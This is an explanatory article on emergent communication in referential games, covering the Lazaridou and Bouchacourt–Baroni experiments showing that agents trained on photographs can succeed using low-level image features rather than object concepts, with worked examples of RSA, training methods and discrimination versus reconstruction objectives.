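# Agents that communicate about low-level image features instead of object concepts

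## How referential games work and what their designers expected

A referential game is a cooperative game in which a sender produces a message that must let a receiver pick a target out of a set of candidates. Researchers in emergent communication, the study of how artificial agents learn to signal to one another without a starting language, have two neural networks play it with photographs. Both networks earn a reward when the receiver picks the right photograph, but the researchers don't specify what any message should mean. Many of them hoped the messages would name objects, with one symbol for dogs, say, and another for chairs. Bouchacourt and Baroni challenged this expectation in *How agents see things* (2018), which found that agents trained on photographs could communicate almost as well about random noise.

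### One round of the game

*Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020), a survey of the field, illustrates the game with photographs of a dog and a car. The car is the target and the dog is the distractor, the term for any candidate the receiver should not pick.

A visual network first turns each photograph into a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. The sender receives both vectors, with the target's marked. It computes a score for every symbol in a fixed vocabulary of, say, 100 symbols, converts the scores into probabilities, and samples one symbol from them. Suppose it draws symbol 37. At the start of training, this symbol has no meaning beyond its position in the vocabulary.

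The receiver gets symbol 37 and the same two photographs, without the mark. It converts the symbol and each photograph into vectors of the same length, then takes the dot product of the symbol's vector with each photograph's (it multiplies matching entries and adds the results). The larger the dot product, the more likely the receiver is to choose that photograph. Both agents get a reward of 1 if it chooses the car and 0 if it chooses the dog. The order of the photographs varies at random between the two agents, because otherwise they could win by using one symbol for "left" and another for "right". A receiver that ignored the message would be right half the time.

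Over many thousands of rounds, the two networks settle on a protocol that maps images to messages and messages to choices. The games otherwise vary a good deal. In *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input* (Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues, 2018), for example, the sender sees only the target and can use several symbols in a message.

### Meaning by convention

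Referential games descend from the signalling games that the philosopher David Lewis described in a 1969 book on convention. Lewis wanted to explain how words could get their meanings by convention without any agreement, since people with no language could hardly have discussed what words should mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) traces this difficulty through Bertrand Russell and W. V. Quine.

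*Convention for One* (2026) describes the simplest signalling game, in which the world is in one of two states. The sender observes the state and sends one of two signals, a or b. The receiver observes only the signal and must perform the act that fits the state. The players do equally well whether a goes with state 1 and b with state 2 or the other way round, as long as both use the same assignment, so the signals get their meaning from the players' shared practice. Lewis assumed that players chose their policies rationally. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* recounts how Brian Skyrms later replaced rational choice with natural selection or simple learning. Neural networks that adjust their weights in response to reward follow Skyrms's approach.

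In Lewis's small game, the modeller lists the states in advance, so there is little doubt about what a successful signal conveys. This is harder to tell with photographs, because two photographs differ in many ways and the agents earn a reward for any signal that distinguishes them.

In one round of a game, the sender might have to help the receiver pick a photograph of a dog on snow over one of a car in a dark garage. The designers expect the message to name the *concept*, the object category, which here is dog. The sender could instead use a *low-level feature*, a property of the input that a program can compute without recognising any object, such as the picture's average brightness or a weighted sum of the numbers in its vector. If the sender emits symbol 1 whenever the target is the brighter picture and symbol 2 whenever it is the darker one, the receiver picks the snow scene and both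 agents collect their reward without having to recognise the dog. Brightness is then a *proxy*, a feature that earns the reward in place of the concept. Lazaridou and Baroni make the same point, noting that agents that compared average pixel intensity in patches of the two images might need as few as two symbols to discriminate pictures from 500 categories.

### What a pretrained visual network supplies

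The designers had reason to expect the agents to communicate about objects rather than brightness. In most of the early experiments, the agents received vectors instead of raw pixels. These vectors came from a visual network that other researchers had already trained to classify photographs, using a very large collection of images labelled by humans. In the last few layers of such a network, pictures of the same kind of object tend to have similar vectors, so much of the work of recognising objects was done before the agents received their inputs.

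This head start also complicates any claim that the agents discovered concepts for themselves. Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni (2021), in *Interpretable agent communication from scratch*, point out that systems of this type relied in effect on all the human annotation used to train the visual network. A vector that contains information about objects also contains much other information, and the agents can use any of it that helps them win the game.

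### Training through a discrete symbol

Neural networks usually learn by backpropagation, which works backwards from the error at the output to calculate how a small change in each weight would alter that error. A discrete symbol blocks this calculation because a slight change in the sender's weights either leaves the symbol it sends unchanged or replaces it with another, so the receiver's error doesn't vary smoothly with the sender's weights. Samiei and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *VQEL*, identify two predominant ways around this problem, REINFORCE and Gumbel-Softmax.

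REINFORCE comes from Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. The sender draws a symbol, the round plays out, and the algorithm then changes each weight *w* by

Δ*w* = α (*r* − *b*) ∂ ln *p* / ∂*w*

Here *p* is the probability the sender assigned to the symbol it drew, *r* is the reward, α is a step size, and *b* is a baseline, often a running average of past rewards. After a win, *r* exceeds *b* and the update makes that symbol more probable for that input, while a loss makes it less probable. Williams proved that the average update points in a direction that raises the expected reward. Individual updates are noisy because the sender learns from a single number per round, and a reward of 0 may come from the receiver misreading a good symbol.

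Gumbel-Softmax replaces the single symbol, during training only, with a blend of all of them. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, give the share of symbol *i* in the blend as

*y*ᵢ = exp((ln πᵢ + *g*ᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((ln πⱼ + *g*ⱼ)/τ)

where πᵢ is the sender's probability for symbol *i* and each *g*ᵢ is a fresh random number from a bell-like, lopsided distribution called the Gumbel. The noise does the job of drawing at random, because the symbol with the largest value of ln πᵢ + *g*ᵢ is a fair draw from the sender's probabilities. The temperature τ controls how sharp the blend is: near zero almost all of it falls on one symbol, and at high values the shares are nearly equal. Since the shares vary smoothly with the sender's weights, backpropagation can run from the receiver's error through the blend and into the sender. Low temperatures give messages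 close to real symbols but noisier gradients, so Jang and colleagues start high and lower the temperature as training goes on. At test time the sender goes back to emitting one discrete symbol.

Both methods are still in common use. *NeLLCom-Lex* (2025) applies REINFORCE to a game about colours, and *CtD* (2026) includes Gumbel-Softmax as a standard baseline. The choice of method matters little for whether agents communicate about object concepts, because both methods improve success at the game and neither objective includes a term for naming objects.

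### The experiment with 463 concepts

Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016) set the pattern for games with realistic photographs in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*. They took 463 everyday concepts, such as cat, apple and car, which psychologists had sorted into 20 broader categories, such as mammal and weapon. For each concept, they sampled 100 photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled image collection. Every round used two different concepts and one photograph of each. A pretrained visual network called VGG converted each photograph into a vector, taken either from its final layer of 1,000 class probabilities or from the layer before it, which has 4,096 numbers. The agents learned by REINFORCE over 50,000 training games, with a vocabulary of 10 or 100 symbols.

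They built two kinds of sender, both of which see the target and the distractor. The "agnostic" sender converts each image vector into 50 numbers, joins the two lists end to end, and passes the result through an ordinary layer of weights to get symbol scores. The "informed" sender also converts each image vector into 50 numbers, but it combines the two lists entry by entry, using 20 small filters that each have one weight for the target's entry and one for the distractor's. A filter with weights of 1 and −1, for instance, would subtract the distractor's entry from the target's. A further filter merges the 20 results into symbol scores. The agnostic sender could in principle learn the same computation, but the informed sender has the comparison built into its design.

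Pairs with an informed sender picked the right image in 100% of test games, and pairs with an agnostic sender did so in 99%. Of the 100 available symbols, informed senders used 38 or 58, depending on which VGG layer they received, while agnostic senders used two. The images covered 463 kinds of object, so the agnostic senders' success suggests that winning this game takes very little vocabulary.

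To find out whether the symbols matched object categories, Lazaridou and colleagues assigned each object to the symbol that the sender used most often when that object was the target. Objects assigned to the same symbol formed a cluster. The researchers then measured the clusters' *purity*, the proportion of objects that belong to the most common category in their cluster. If guns and bayonets share a symbol and cows have another, purity is high. They compared the result with the purity expected if objects were assigned to symbols at random.

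The best score was 46%, from the informed sender with 58 symbols and the 1,000 class probabilities as input. That was 27 percentage points above chance, and every configuration beat chance by a statistically significant margin. Even the two-symbol protocols seemed, on inspection, to divide objects roughly into living and non-living. Still, more than half the objects under the best protocol were in a cluster where some other category was more common, even though the input comes close to stating the label. The test was also lenient. It used 20 broad categories, and each of the 58 symbols covered an average of eight of the 463 concepts, so a high score would have shown something like a word for "mammal" rather than "dog".

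### Why they added a second game

In this first version, the same-image game, both agents see identical pictures, so they can coordinate on any detail. Lazaridou and colleagues started from a result in game theory that players can coordinate only on common knowledge, meaning facts that each knows, knows the other knows, and so on. They reasoned that if the pictures' details were not common knowledge, the agents would have to use something more abstract. In the different-image game, the two agents therefore get different photographs of the same two concepts. When the target is dog, the sender might see a Chihuahua and the receiver a Boston terrier.

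The results below are for agents that worked from the 4,096-number vectors, the input common to both games.

| Sender and vocabulary | Game | Success | Symbols used | Purity | Points above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed, 100 | same-image | 100% | 38 | 41% | 23 |
| Informed, 100 | different-image | 100% | 43 | 45% | 21 |
| Informed, 10 | same-image | 100% | 10 | 32% | 17 |
| Informed, 10 | different-image | 100% | 10 | 37% | 19 |
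| Agnostic, 100 | same-image | 99% | 2 | 19% | 15 |
| Agnostic, 100 | different-image | 92% | 2 | 23% | 7 |
| Agnostic, 10 | same-image | 99% | 2 | 21% | 15 |
| Agnostic, 10 | different-image | 98% | 3 | 28% | 12 |

Lazaridou and colleagues reported a small rise in purity, as they had expected. They found the effect much clearer in a plot, where objects with similar vectors more often shared a symbol. Raw purity rose in all four configurations, but its margin over chance shrank in three, so the numbers only weakly support the idea that the second game had pushed the agents towards concepts.

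A third experiment gives some idea of what a protocol with real names looks like. The sender switched at random between playing the game and a supervised task that taught it the conventional labels of 100 objects. Success stayed at 100%, the sender used 88 symbols, and purity rose to 70%, 37 points above chance. When the target was one of the labelled objects, the sender produced exactly the right label 47% of the time, compared with 1% by chance. People who saw one of the sender's words next to a pair of unfamiliar images picked the intended image 68% of the time. These results depended on the supervised task and did not come from the game alone.

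### From success to the question of concepts

The designers had recognized the risk in an earlier pilot of the game, *Towards Multi-Agent Communication-Based Language Learning* (2016), which warned that successful protocols might not line up with the meanings of natural language. Lazaridou and colleagues nonetheless suggested that the symbols captured general conceptual properties of the objects rather than low-level visual ones. *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (2017) noted that other groups were reporting codes that people could interpret, but its own agents earned near-perfect rewards with codes that people could not interpret. Bouchacourt and Baroni later called the symbol evidence from the same-image game inconclusive.

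Above-chance purity doesn't show that symbols name object categories. VGG gives similar vectors to similar objects, so a symbol tied to an arbitrary weighted sum of vector entries would also tend to be used more often for guns than for cows, or the reverse, without naming anything. A purity of 41% and a success rate of 100% are compatible with either a rough vocabulary of categories or a proxy that correlates with them. The later experiments therefore had to test directly whether agents that succeed at the game name objects at all.

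## The 2018 experiment with noise images

Purity scores are based on the sender's choice of symbols, so they don't measure what either agent has learned from the photographs. Bouchacourt and Baroni, both at Facebook AI Research, presented a more direct test at EMNLP, a natural language processing conference, in 2018. They objected that most studies analysed how agents used symbols and paid little or no attention to how the agents represented the pictures. Baroni had helped design the 463-concept game, so the new study was partly a check on his own earlier conclusions.

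### Rebuilding the two games

Bouchacourt and Baroni re-implemented the same-image game and the different-image game with the same settings as Lazaridou and colleagues. They kept only the informed sender, which had worked better than the other design. As before, each agent learned to convert VGG's 4,096 numbers into a vector of 50 numbers. These shorter vectors are the agent's *representations* of the images, and the researchers wanted to know how training affected them.

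The agents trained on 50,000 batches of 32 image pairs, or 1.6 million pairs, with a vocabulary of 100 symbols. The same patterns appeared with vocabularies of 2 to 1,000 symbols, and the results were very similar when the agents received VGG's 1,000 class probabilities as input instead. The findings therefore don't depend on a small vocabulary or on an input layer with little object information.

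Bouchacourt and Baroni ran each game 100 times from different random seeds. Each seed gives the networks different starting weights, which can lead to different protocols, so a single run could be misleading. They counted a run as successful if the agents' average reward on validation pairs reached 80%. In the same-image game, 96 of the 100 runs succeeded. In the different-image game only 19 did, although Lazaridou and colleagues had reported 100% success for the same sender. Bouchacourt and Baroni don't explain the difference, and their averages for successful different-image agents are based on only those 19 runs.

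For the measurements, they sampled ten more photographs per concept, none of which the agents had seen in training. This gave them 4,610 images, slightly fewer than planned because ImageNet didn't have enough extra photographs of two concepts.

### How RSA compares two sets of representations

The sender's vector for a photograph has 50 entries and VGG's has 4,096, so the two can't be compared entry by entry. The two agents' vectors can't be compared that way either, because each agent learns its own conversion, and the seventh entry in one vector may be unrelated to the seventh entry in the other.

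Neuroscientists face the same problem when they compare brain activity with a computational model, or one person's brain activity with another's. In *Representational similarity analysis* (2008), Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, Marieke Mur and Peter Bandettini proposed comparing which items each system represents as similar, instead of comparing the activity patterns directly.

Bouchacourt and Baroni borrowed this method, RSA for short. Within each set of representations, they calculated the *cosine similarity* of the two vectors for every possible pair of images. This is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. This gave three lists of similarities, one each for the input, the sender and the receiver. The RSA score for any two of these is the *Spearman correlation* between their lists,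 which depends only on rank order. It is 1 if both lists put the pairs in the same order, around 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, recommend rank correlations because they don't assume that similarities in one system are a linear function of similarities in another.

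A made-up example uses four photographs: dog A, dog B, a cat and a car. To keep the arithmetic easy, each vector is an arrow on a flat page, and only its direction matters. In the input, the four arrows point at 0°, 10°, 30° and 90°. In the sender's representations they point at 50°, 0°, 10° and 75°, and in the receiver's at 55°, 0°, 20° and 80°. Both agents have moved dog A away from dog B and towards the car. The table gives the cosine similarity of each pair, with its rank in brackets.

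| Pair | Input | Sender | Receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog A, dog B | 0.98 (1) | 0.64 (4) | 0.57 (4) |
| dog B, cat | 0.94 (2) | 0.98 (1) | 0.94 (1) |
| dog A, cat | 0.87 (3) | 0.77 (3) | 0.82 (3) |
| cat, car | 0.50 (4) | 0.42 (5) | 0.50 (5) |
| dog B, car | 0.17 (5) | 0.26 (6) | 0.17 (6) |
| dog A, car | 0.00 (6) | 0.91 (2) | 0.91 (2) |

When there are *n* pairs and no ties, the Spearman correlation is

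ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *d* is the difference between a pair's ranks in the two lists. For the input and the sender, the differences are 3, 1, 0, 1, 1 and 4. Their squares add up to 28, so ρ = 1 − 168/210 = 0.2. The sender and the receiver have identical ranks, so their RSA score is 1, even though the similarities themselves differ. These two agents agree perfectly about which pictures are alike, but their view has little to do with the input's. In the actual experiment, the 4,610 test images gave more than ten million pairs to rank.

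### The agents agreed with each other and drifted from the input

Bouchacourt and Baroni had predicted that training would bring the agents' representations closer to each other and to the input. VGG's vectors already reflected object categories, so it would have made sense for the agents to preserve the similarities in the input and attach symbols to them.

Only the first half of this prediction held. Bouchacourt and Baroni averaged the scores at the end of training over the successful and the failed runs of each game:

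| Game | Runs | Sender and receiver | Sender and input | Receiver and input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-image, successful | 96 | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Same-image, failed | 4 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Different-image, successful | 19 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Different-image, failed | 81 | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.34 |

In the same-image game, the similarity structures of successful agents matched each other almost perfectly, with a score of 0.98, but each agent's match with the input was only 0.33. The different-image game showed a weaker version of this pattern.

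Bouchacourt and Baroni also followed the scores during training in the best same-image run. All the scores started above zero, partly because the two networks had similar architectures and starting weights, and partly because even an untrained network preserves some features of its input. Over the first few hundred games, the sender moved closer to the input but the receiver didn't. Then the two agents moved closer to each other and further from the input, and the scores were stable from about 10,000 games onwards. Bouchacourt and Baroni inferred that the agents seem to have to drift from the input to establish communication.

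The failed same-image runs fit the idea that drifting from the input helps agents communicate, since those agents stayed closer to it, at 0.58 and 0.42, but there were only four such runs. The different-image game had 81 failures, and there the failed agents were, if anything, slightly further from the input than the successful ones. Agents matched the input weakly in both games, but only the same-image game provides evidence that drifting helps. The failed different-image agents also reached 0.74 with each other, which suggests that a fairly similar view of the images isn't enough for agents to communicate.

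### Had the agents only stopped telling dogs apart?

One harmless explanation for the drift was that agents might gradually lose the ability to distinguish one dog from another, because the game never requires it. Psychologists call a similar effect in people *categorical perception*, in which sensitivity to differences within a category fades while differences between categories remain clear. Such agents would match the input poorly because they had discarded details that VGG keeps, but they would be relying on object concepts even more.

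If the agents blur the differences between dogs, two pictures of dogs should be more alike in the sender's representations than in the input. Bouchacourt and Baroni checked this by measuring similarity in standard deviations above the mean, so a positive score means that pictures of the same concept are more alike than an average pair. They repeated the measurement for broader classes, such as mammal and furniture.

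| Pairs of images from | Input | Sender, same-image game | Sender, different-image game |
|---|---|---|---|
| the same concept | 1.94 | 0.57 | 1.07 |
| the same broader class | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.75 |

Same-concept similarity fell from 1.94 to 0.57 in the same-image game, whereas blurring would have raised it. It also fell in the different-image game, but by less. The only result that favoured concepts was a small rise for broader classes in the different-image game, from 0.61 to 0.75, which Bouchacourt and Baroni called encouraging.

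They also looked at the pairs of images whose similarity had changed the most. Two photographs of avocados, which look reasonably alike to a person, had a cosine similarity of 0.82 in the input, −0.27 in the sender's representations and −0.59 in the receiver's. The similarity between a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 in the input to 0.94 for the sender and 0.95 for the receiver. These are extreme cases, but they make it hard to believe that the agents had only refined VGG's categories.

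The averages are less extreme. A score of 0.57 is above zero, so pictures of the same concept were still somewhat more alike than an average pair. Training in the same-image game weakened the object information in the sender's representations but did not remove it.

### Testing the agents on noise

By this point Bouchacourt and Baroni suspected that the agents were comparing low-level properties of the two images, whichever game they had learned. If so, the agents should still be able to play when the images contained no objects.

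To test this, Bouchacourt and Baroni gave the trained agents pairs of *noise vectors* in place of VGG's output vectors, without passing any noise images through VGG. Each noise vector was a list of random numbers from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They divided each noise vector by its length, as they had done with every input vector during training, so a different standard deviation would have made no difference. Dessì and colleagues later ran a version of the test with random pixels.

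One of two noise vectors may have a larger weighted sum of entries than the other, even though neither contains a dog, chair or other object for a message to name. A sender and receiver that had learned to coordinate on such sums could do so with noise in much the same way, provided that both saw the same two vectors.

| Agents trained on | Tested on same images | Tested on different images | Tested on noise |
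|---|---|---|---|
| Same-image game | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different-image game | 98% | 83% | 87% |

Chance is 50%. Each score is an average over ten test runs of 1,000 batches of 32 pairs. All the scores in a row come from a single pair of agents, the best of 100 seeds in cross-validation, so the table shows how the strongest agents in each game performed, not typical ones.

The same-image agents' accuracy fell by only five percentage points when noise replaced the photographs, but by 28 points when the two agents saw different photographs of the same concepts. If their messages had named concepts, showing the two agents different dogs should hardly have lowered their accuracy, and noise should have left the receiver guessing.

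The different-image agents' result is more surprising, because Lazaridou and colleagues had designed the different-image game to stop agents from relying on the details of a picture. These agents scored 87% on noise, four points more than on the game they had trained for. But both agents saw identical input in the noise test, which makes any round easier. Their 98% on same images is a fairer baseline, and against it they lost 11 points, about twice as many as the same-image agents. The different-image game may have pushed them to rely a little more on something specific to photographs, but with one pair of agents per game, it's hard to be sure.

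The same-image agents also scored 72% on different images, well above chance, so their messages must have carried some information that two photographs of the same concept share. As with the purity scores, the agents wouldn't need names for objects to do this, since a low-level comparison that works for one dog will often work for another.

Bouchacourt and Baroni took the noise scores as confirmation that the agents could communicate about input with no conceptual content, which follows directly from the table. They also took the scores to suggest that the agents hadn't extracted any concept-level information in training, such as features for recognising dogs or chairs. The scores support this second conclusion less directly, since agents that can fall back on low-level features for noise might still use concept-level information for photographs.

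### Swapping the target

In their last test, Bouchacourt and Baroni checked whether the sender's symbol depended on the target alone or on how the target compared with the distractor. They presented 1,000 pairs of noise vectors to the sender, once with each vector as the target, and recorded whether its most probable symbol changed. In both games, the symbol changed for more than 99% of the pairs, on average over ten runs with the best seed. They took this as a sign that the agents compare the two inputs and don't use symbols for stable properties of either one.

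A change of symbol isn't surprising in itself, because any successful sender has to change its symbol most of the time when the target changes. If it kept the same symbol, the receiver couldn't tell that the target had changed. A sender that named objects would also switch from "dog" to "car" when the car became the target.

The symbol changed more than 99% of the time, which supports their reading that the sender compares the target with the distractor. If the sender ignored the distractor and had a fixed symbol for every noise vector, two random vectors would sometimes share a symbol by coincidence. With a vocabulary of 100 symbols, this would happen for at least 1% of pairs on average, even if the sender used all 100 equally often. With about 40 symbols in use, as in the original experiments with this sender, it would happen for at least 2.5%. The observed rate of change is therefore slightly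 higher than such a sender could be expected to reach. The margin is narrow, but the informed sender would also be expected to make a comparison, because its filters combine the target and the distractor from the start.

### The conclusion and the comparison with human dialogue

Bouchacourt and Baroni concluded that training had tuned the agents' representations to distinguish images by "inscrutable low-level relational properties", and that the representations don't capture general conceptual properties of objects. "Relational" refers to the comparison between the two images. "Inscrutable" is fair because none of the tests identified which properties the agents used.

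In 1996 the psychologists Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark described *conceptual pacts*, temporary agreements between speakers about how to think of an object while they talk about it. Bouchacourt and Baroni suggested that the agents form something similar, because their representations align with each other while drifting away from properties that people would recognise. However, two people who agree to call one of several shoes "the loafer" both still know that it's a shoe, and a third person can usually work out what they mean. Nobody had a comparable way to interpret the agents' symbols.

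For future work, they proposed keeping the agents' representations more faithful to the input and designing games that give agents stronger reasons to communicate as people do.

Facebook's *Toward a deeper understanding of the way AI agents see things* (2018), a short summary for the company's engineering blog, put the result more strongly, stating that the agents had "no conceptual grasp" of what the images represented. The measurements don't quite support this, because some same-concept similarity survived training and the same-image agents beat chance on different photographs. Dessì and colleagues, including Baroni, later wrote more mildly that the noise result suggested the agents' code "(also)" denoted low-level features, so it may have carried some object information as well.

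Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues (2019) included an implementation of the game in *EGG*, a free software toolkit, so other researchers could soon repeat the experiment. The noise test has since become a sanity check for new systems. For example, the agents in *Referential communication in heterogeneous communities of pre-trained visual deep networks* (2023) performed at chance on noise after training on photographs.

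## Why agents can win without object concepts

The noise scores are less surprising once the reward is written out. A referential game trains the agents on a *discrimination objective*, which depends only on how well the receiver tells the target from the distractors. Suppose a round has *n* candidates, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, with the target at a random position *t*, and the sender emits message *m*. A reward of 1 for a correct choice trains both agents to raise the average of

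*R*(*t* | *m*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ)

which is the probability that the receiver gives to the right position. Many later systems minimise the average of −ln *R* instead, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily. Under either version, two protocols do equally well if the receiver gives the right position the same probabilities, even if only one of them names objects.

### Winning with two symbols

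In the games that Bouchacourt and Baroni rebuilt, the sender sees both pictures, so it can compare them by a weighted sum of their entries just as it could by brightness. The sum is *g*(*x*) = *w* · *x*, where *w* is a fixed list of weights that both agents share. The sender emits "higher" if the target has the larger sum and "lower" if the distractor does. The receiver computes both sums and picks the picture with the larger sum if the message is "higher" and the other picture if it is "lower".

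As an illustration, take inputs with three entries and weights of 1, −1 and 2:

| Input | Entries | *g*(*x*) |
|---|---|---|
| Dog photograph | 0.2, 0.9, 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Car photograph | 0.7, 0.1, 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Noise A | −1.3, 0.4, 0.6 | −0.5 |
| Noise B | 0.8, 1.1, −0.9 | −2.1 |

If the car is the target, the sender emits "higher" and the receiver picks the car. If noise A is the target and noise B the distractor, the sender again emits "higher" and the receiver picks correctly. The agents win on every pair whose sums differ, and two random noise vectors almost never have the same sum. When the target and distractor swap places, the symbol always changes.

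Almost any weights would work. With a weight of 1 on one entry and 0 on the rest, the agents would compare a single input value. Before the noise experiment, Evtimova, Drozdov and colleagues (2017) had warned in *Emergent Communication in a Multi-Modal, Multi-Step Referential Game* that agents with the same kind of input might solve a game by communicating the value of an arbitrary pixel. They gave the sender photographs of mammals and the receiver written descriptions, so that the receiver could not directly use a pixel value. The agents could still use a proxy if it correlated with the descriptions, as a white background might correlate with descriptions of Arctic animals.

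The comparison protocol fits the 2018 results on noise and on swapped targets. It could also explain why a cabin and a telephone had nearly identical representations. If an agent's 50 numbers mostly reflected one weighted sum, the representations of any two pictures whose sums had the same sign would have a cosine similarity close to 1.

Bouchacourt and Baroni didn't show that their agents had learned this protocol, and an exact version would have scored 100% on noise instead of 95% or 87%. Small differences between the two agents' weights could explain the gap. For noise that has no preferred direction, the agents' comparisons agree with probability 1 − θ/180°, where θ is the angle between their weight vectors, so a score of 95% corresponds to an angle of 9° and 87% to about 23°. Agents trained on photographs could easily differ by this much, because they only need to agree along the directions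 in which photographs vary.

### Different pictures of the same concepts

In the different-image game, each agent compares its own pair of pictures, and the agents win if the two differences in *g* have the same sign.

Suppose that the two differences follow a joint normal distribution with means of zero and correlation *r*. The agents' chance of success is then

1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

To see why, suppose both differences are scaled to a standard deviation of 1, and the receiver's is *r* times the sender's plus an independent random part. The sender's difference and the random part are the coordinates of a point on a plane, which is equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre. The sign of each agent's difference depends on which side of a line through the centre the point falls, and the two lines meet at an angle of arccos *r*. The signs therefore disagree for a fraction arccos(*r*)/π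 of directions, and subtracting this from 1 gives the formula. The agents do no better than chance when *r* = 0 and always win when *r* = 1.

The 2018 agents scored 72% on different images after same-image training and 83% after different-image training. Under this model, those scores require correlations (*r*) of about 0.64 and 0.86. If each picture's sum is its concept's average plus an independent deviation, *r* is the share of the variation in *g* that lies between concepts. The higher score would therefore mean that about 86% of the variation was between concepts and the rest was between pictures of the same concept.

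That much agreement could come from recognising objects or from colour and texture. Photographs of polar bears tend to be white and photographs of submarines tend to be blue, so a sum that increases with whiteness would usually rank two different polar bears above two different submarines. Even a feature that was perfectly stable across pictures of a concept wouldn't make the symbols names for concepts. A sender with a fixed ranking of all 463 concepts could win every round with "higher" and "lower", using "higher" for a dog in one round and "lower" for the same dog in the next, depending on the other concept shown.

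### When the sender sees only the target

Many games hide the distractors from the sender. Denamganaï (2026) notes in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that a sender that sees all the candidates can tailor its message to exclude particular distractors, whereas a sender that sees only the target needs messages that work against the whole range of possible distractors. With no distractors in view, the sender can't say whether the target is "higher" or "lower" than they are, so it needs a code for each picture.

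The agents could name the picture's category, or they could use a *hash code*, an arbitrary label that identifies an image but carries no information about what it depicts. They could build one by computing 11 different weighted sums and recording whether each is above or below its typical value, which gives 2¹¹, or 2,048, possible codes.

To compare the two options, suppose that a sender has *K* equally likely codes and that the *n* candidates are independent draws from the same collection. The receiver works out every candidate's code and guesses evenly among those that match the message. If *s* candidates share a code, the target is one of them with probability *s*/*n*, and the receiver then picks it with probability 1/*s*. Each code that appears among the candidates therefore adds 1/*n* to the chance of success, however many candidates share it. Any given code is missing with probability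 (1 − 1/*K*)ⁿ, so

expected success = (*K*/*n*)(1 − (1 − 1/*K*)ⁿ)

The table applies this to a perfect code for 1,000 equally common categories and to a random hash with 2,048 codes. The values are calculated for idealised agents, not measured.

| Candidates | Perfect category code | Random hash |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.95% | 99.98% |
| 16 | 99.3% | 99.6% |
| 128 | 93.9% | 97.0% |
| 1,024 | 62.6% | 78.7% |

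With 128 candidates, at least one distractor belongs to the target's category 12% of the time, and a receiver given only the category code must then guess between the matching images. A distractor shares the target's hash only 6% of the time. The reward can therefore favour hashes over concepts, and more strongly as the number of candidates grows.

The hash wins here because it has more codes, and a finer set of concepts would do nearly as well. If the sender split every category in two, with separate codes for light and dark dogs, for example, it would have 2,000 codes and also score about 97%. The ranking also depends on drawing the images independently. If no distractor ever came from the target's category, the perfect category code would always win.

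In the original experiment by Lazaridou and colleagues, agnostic senders won 99% of same-image games with two symbols, which seemed to divide objects roughly into living and non-living. By the same formula, a sender that ignores the distractor can win at most 75% of the time with two codes and two candidates, and the rule that the two pictures always showed different concepts barely changes this limit. The senders must therefore have used the distractor as well, so their symbols can't have meant only "living" and "non-living".

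### Why the discrimination objective allows arbitrary codes

Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024), in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication*, turned this kind of reasoning into general theorems about senders that see only the target. They compared the discrimination objective with a *reconstruction objective*, in which the receiver gets no candidates. It has to produce a copy of the target from the message alone, and the loss is the squared distance between the copy and the original:

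‖*R*(*m*) − *x*‖²

To compare the resulting protocols, they defined a minimum requirement for meaningful messages, *semantic consistency*. A protocol is semantically consistent if two inputs that share a message are, on average, closer together than two inputs chosen at random. Equivalently, the average variance among inputs that share a message must be smaller than the variance of all inputs:

E[Var(*X* | *m*)] < Var(*X*)

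For the discrimination objective, they began with the best possible receiver for a given sender. It rules out every candidate whose message would have been different and divides its probability evenly among the rest. Its loss is then the logarithm of the number of candidates that share the target's message. On average, this number depends only on how often the sender uses each message. With two candidates, the best sender is the one that minimises

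Σ *P*(*m*)²

where *P*(*m*) is the share of inputs that get message *m*. The lowest value comes from using all messages equally often, and Ben Zion and colleagues proved that equal use is also optimal with more candidates. It doesn't matter which inputs share a message, so a sender that groups them at random can still be optimal.

The reconstruction objective behaves differently. The best receiver outputs the average of all the inputs that could have produced the message, so the loss that remains is the variance within each message's group:

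Σ *P*(*m*) Var(*X* | *m*)

The sender has to group similar inputs together to reduce the unexplained variance, which is also the goal of k-means, a standard method for sorting data into clusters. If a semantically consistent protocol is available to the sender, every optimal protocol is semantically consistent, because an inconsistent one would leave more variance unexplained.

Their counterexample for the discrimination objective uses six messages and the twelve whole numbers from −6 to 6, leaving out 0. The sender gives each number the same message as its opposite, so 1 and −1 share a message. The table compares this with a sender that groups neighbours, such as 1 with 2 and −5 with −6.

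| Grouping | Success with two candidates | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | 91.7% | 0.25 |
| Opposites | 91.7% | 15.17 |

Both senders put two numbers in each group, so they do equally well at discrimination. For reconstruction, the receiver's best answer to every message from the second sender is 0. The resulting error of 15.17 equals the variance of the whole set, so the messages don't reduce the error.

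### Similar messages for similar inputs

Semantic consistency doesn't constrain how different messages relate to each other. A protocol could satisfy it even if changing one symbol turned a message for small dogs into a message for lorries. Ben Zion and colleagues therefore defined a stricter property, *spatial meaningfulness*, which also requires inputs with similar messages to be closer together than random pairs of inputs. Two messages could be compared, for example, by counting the positions at which their symbols differ.

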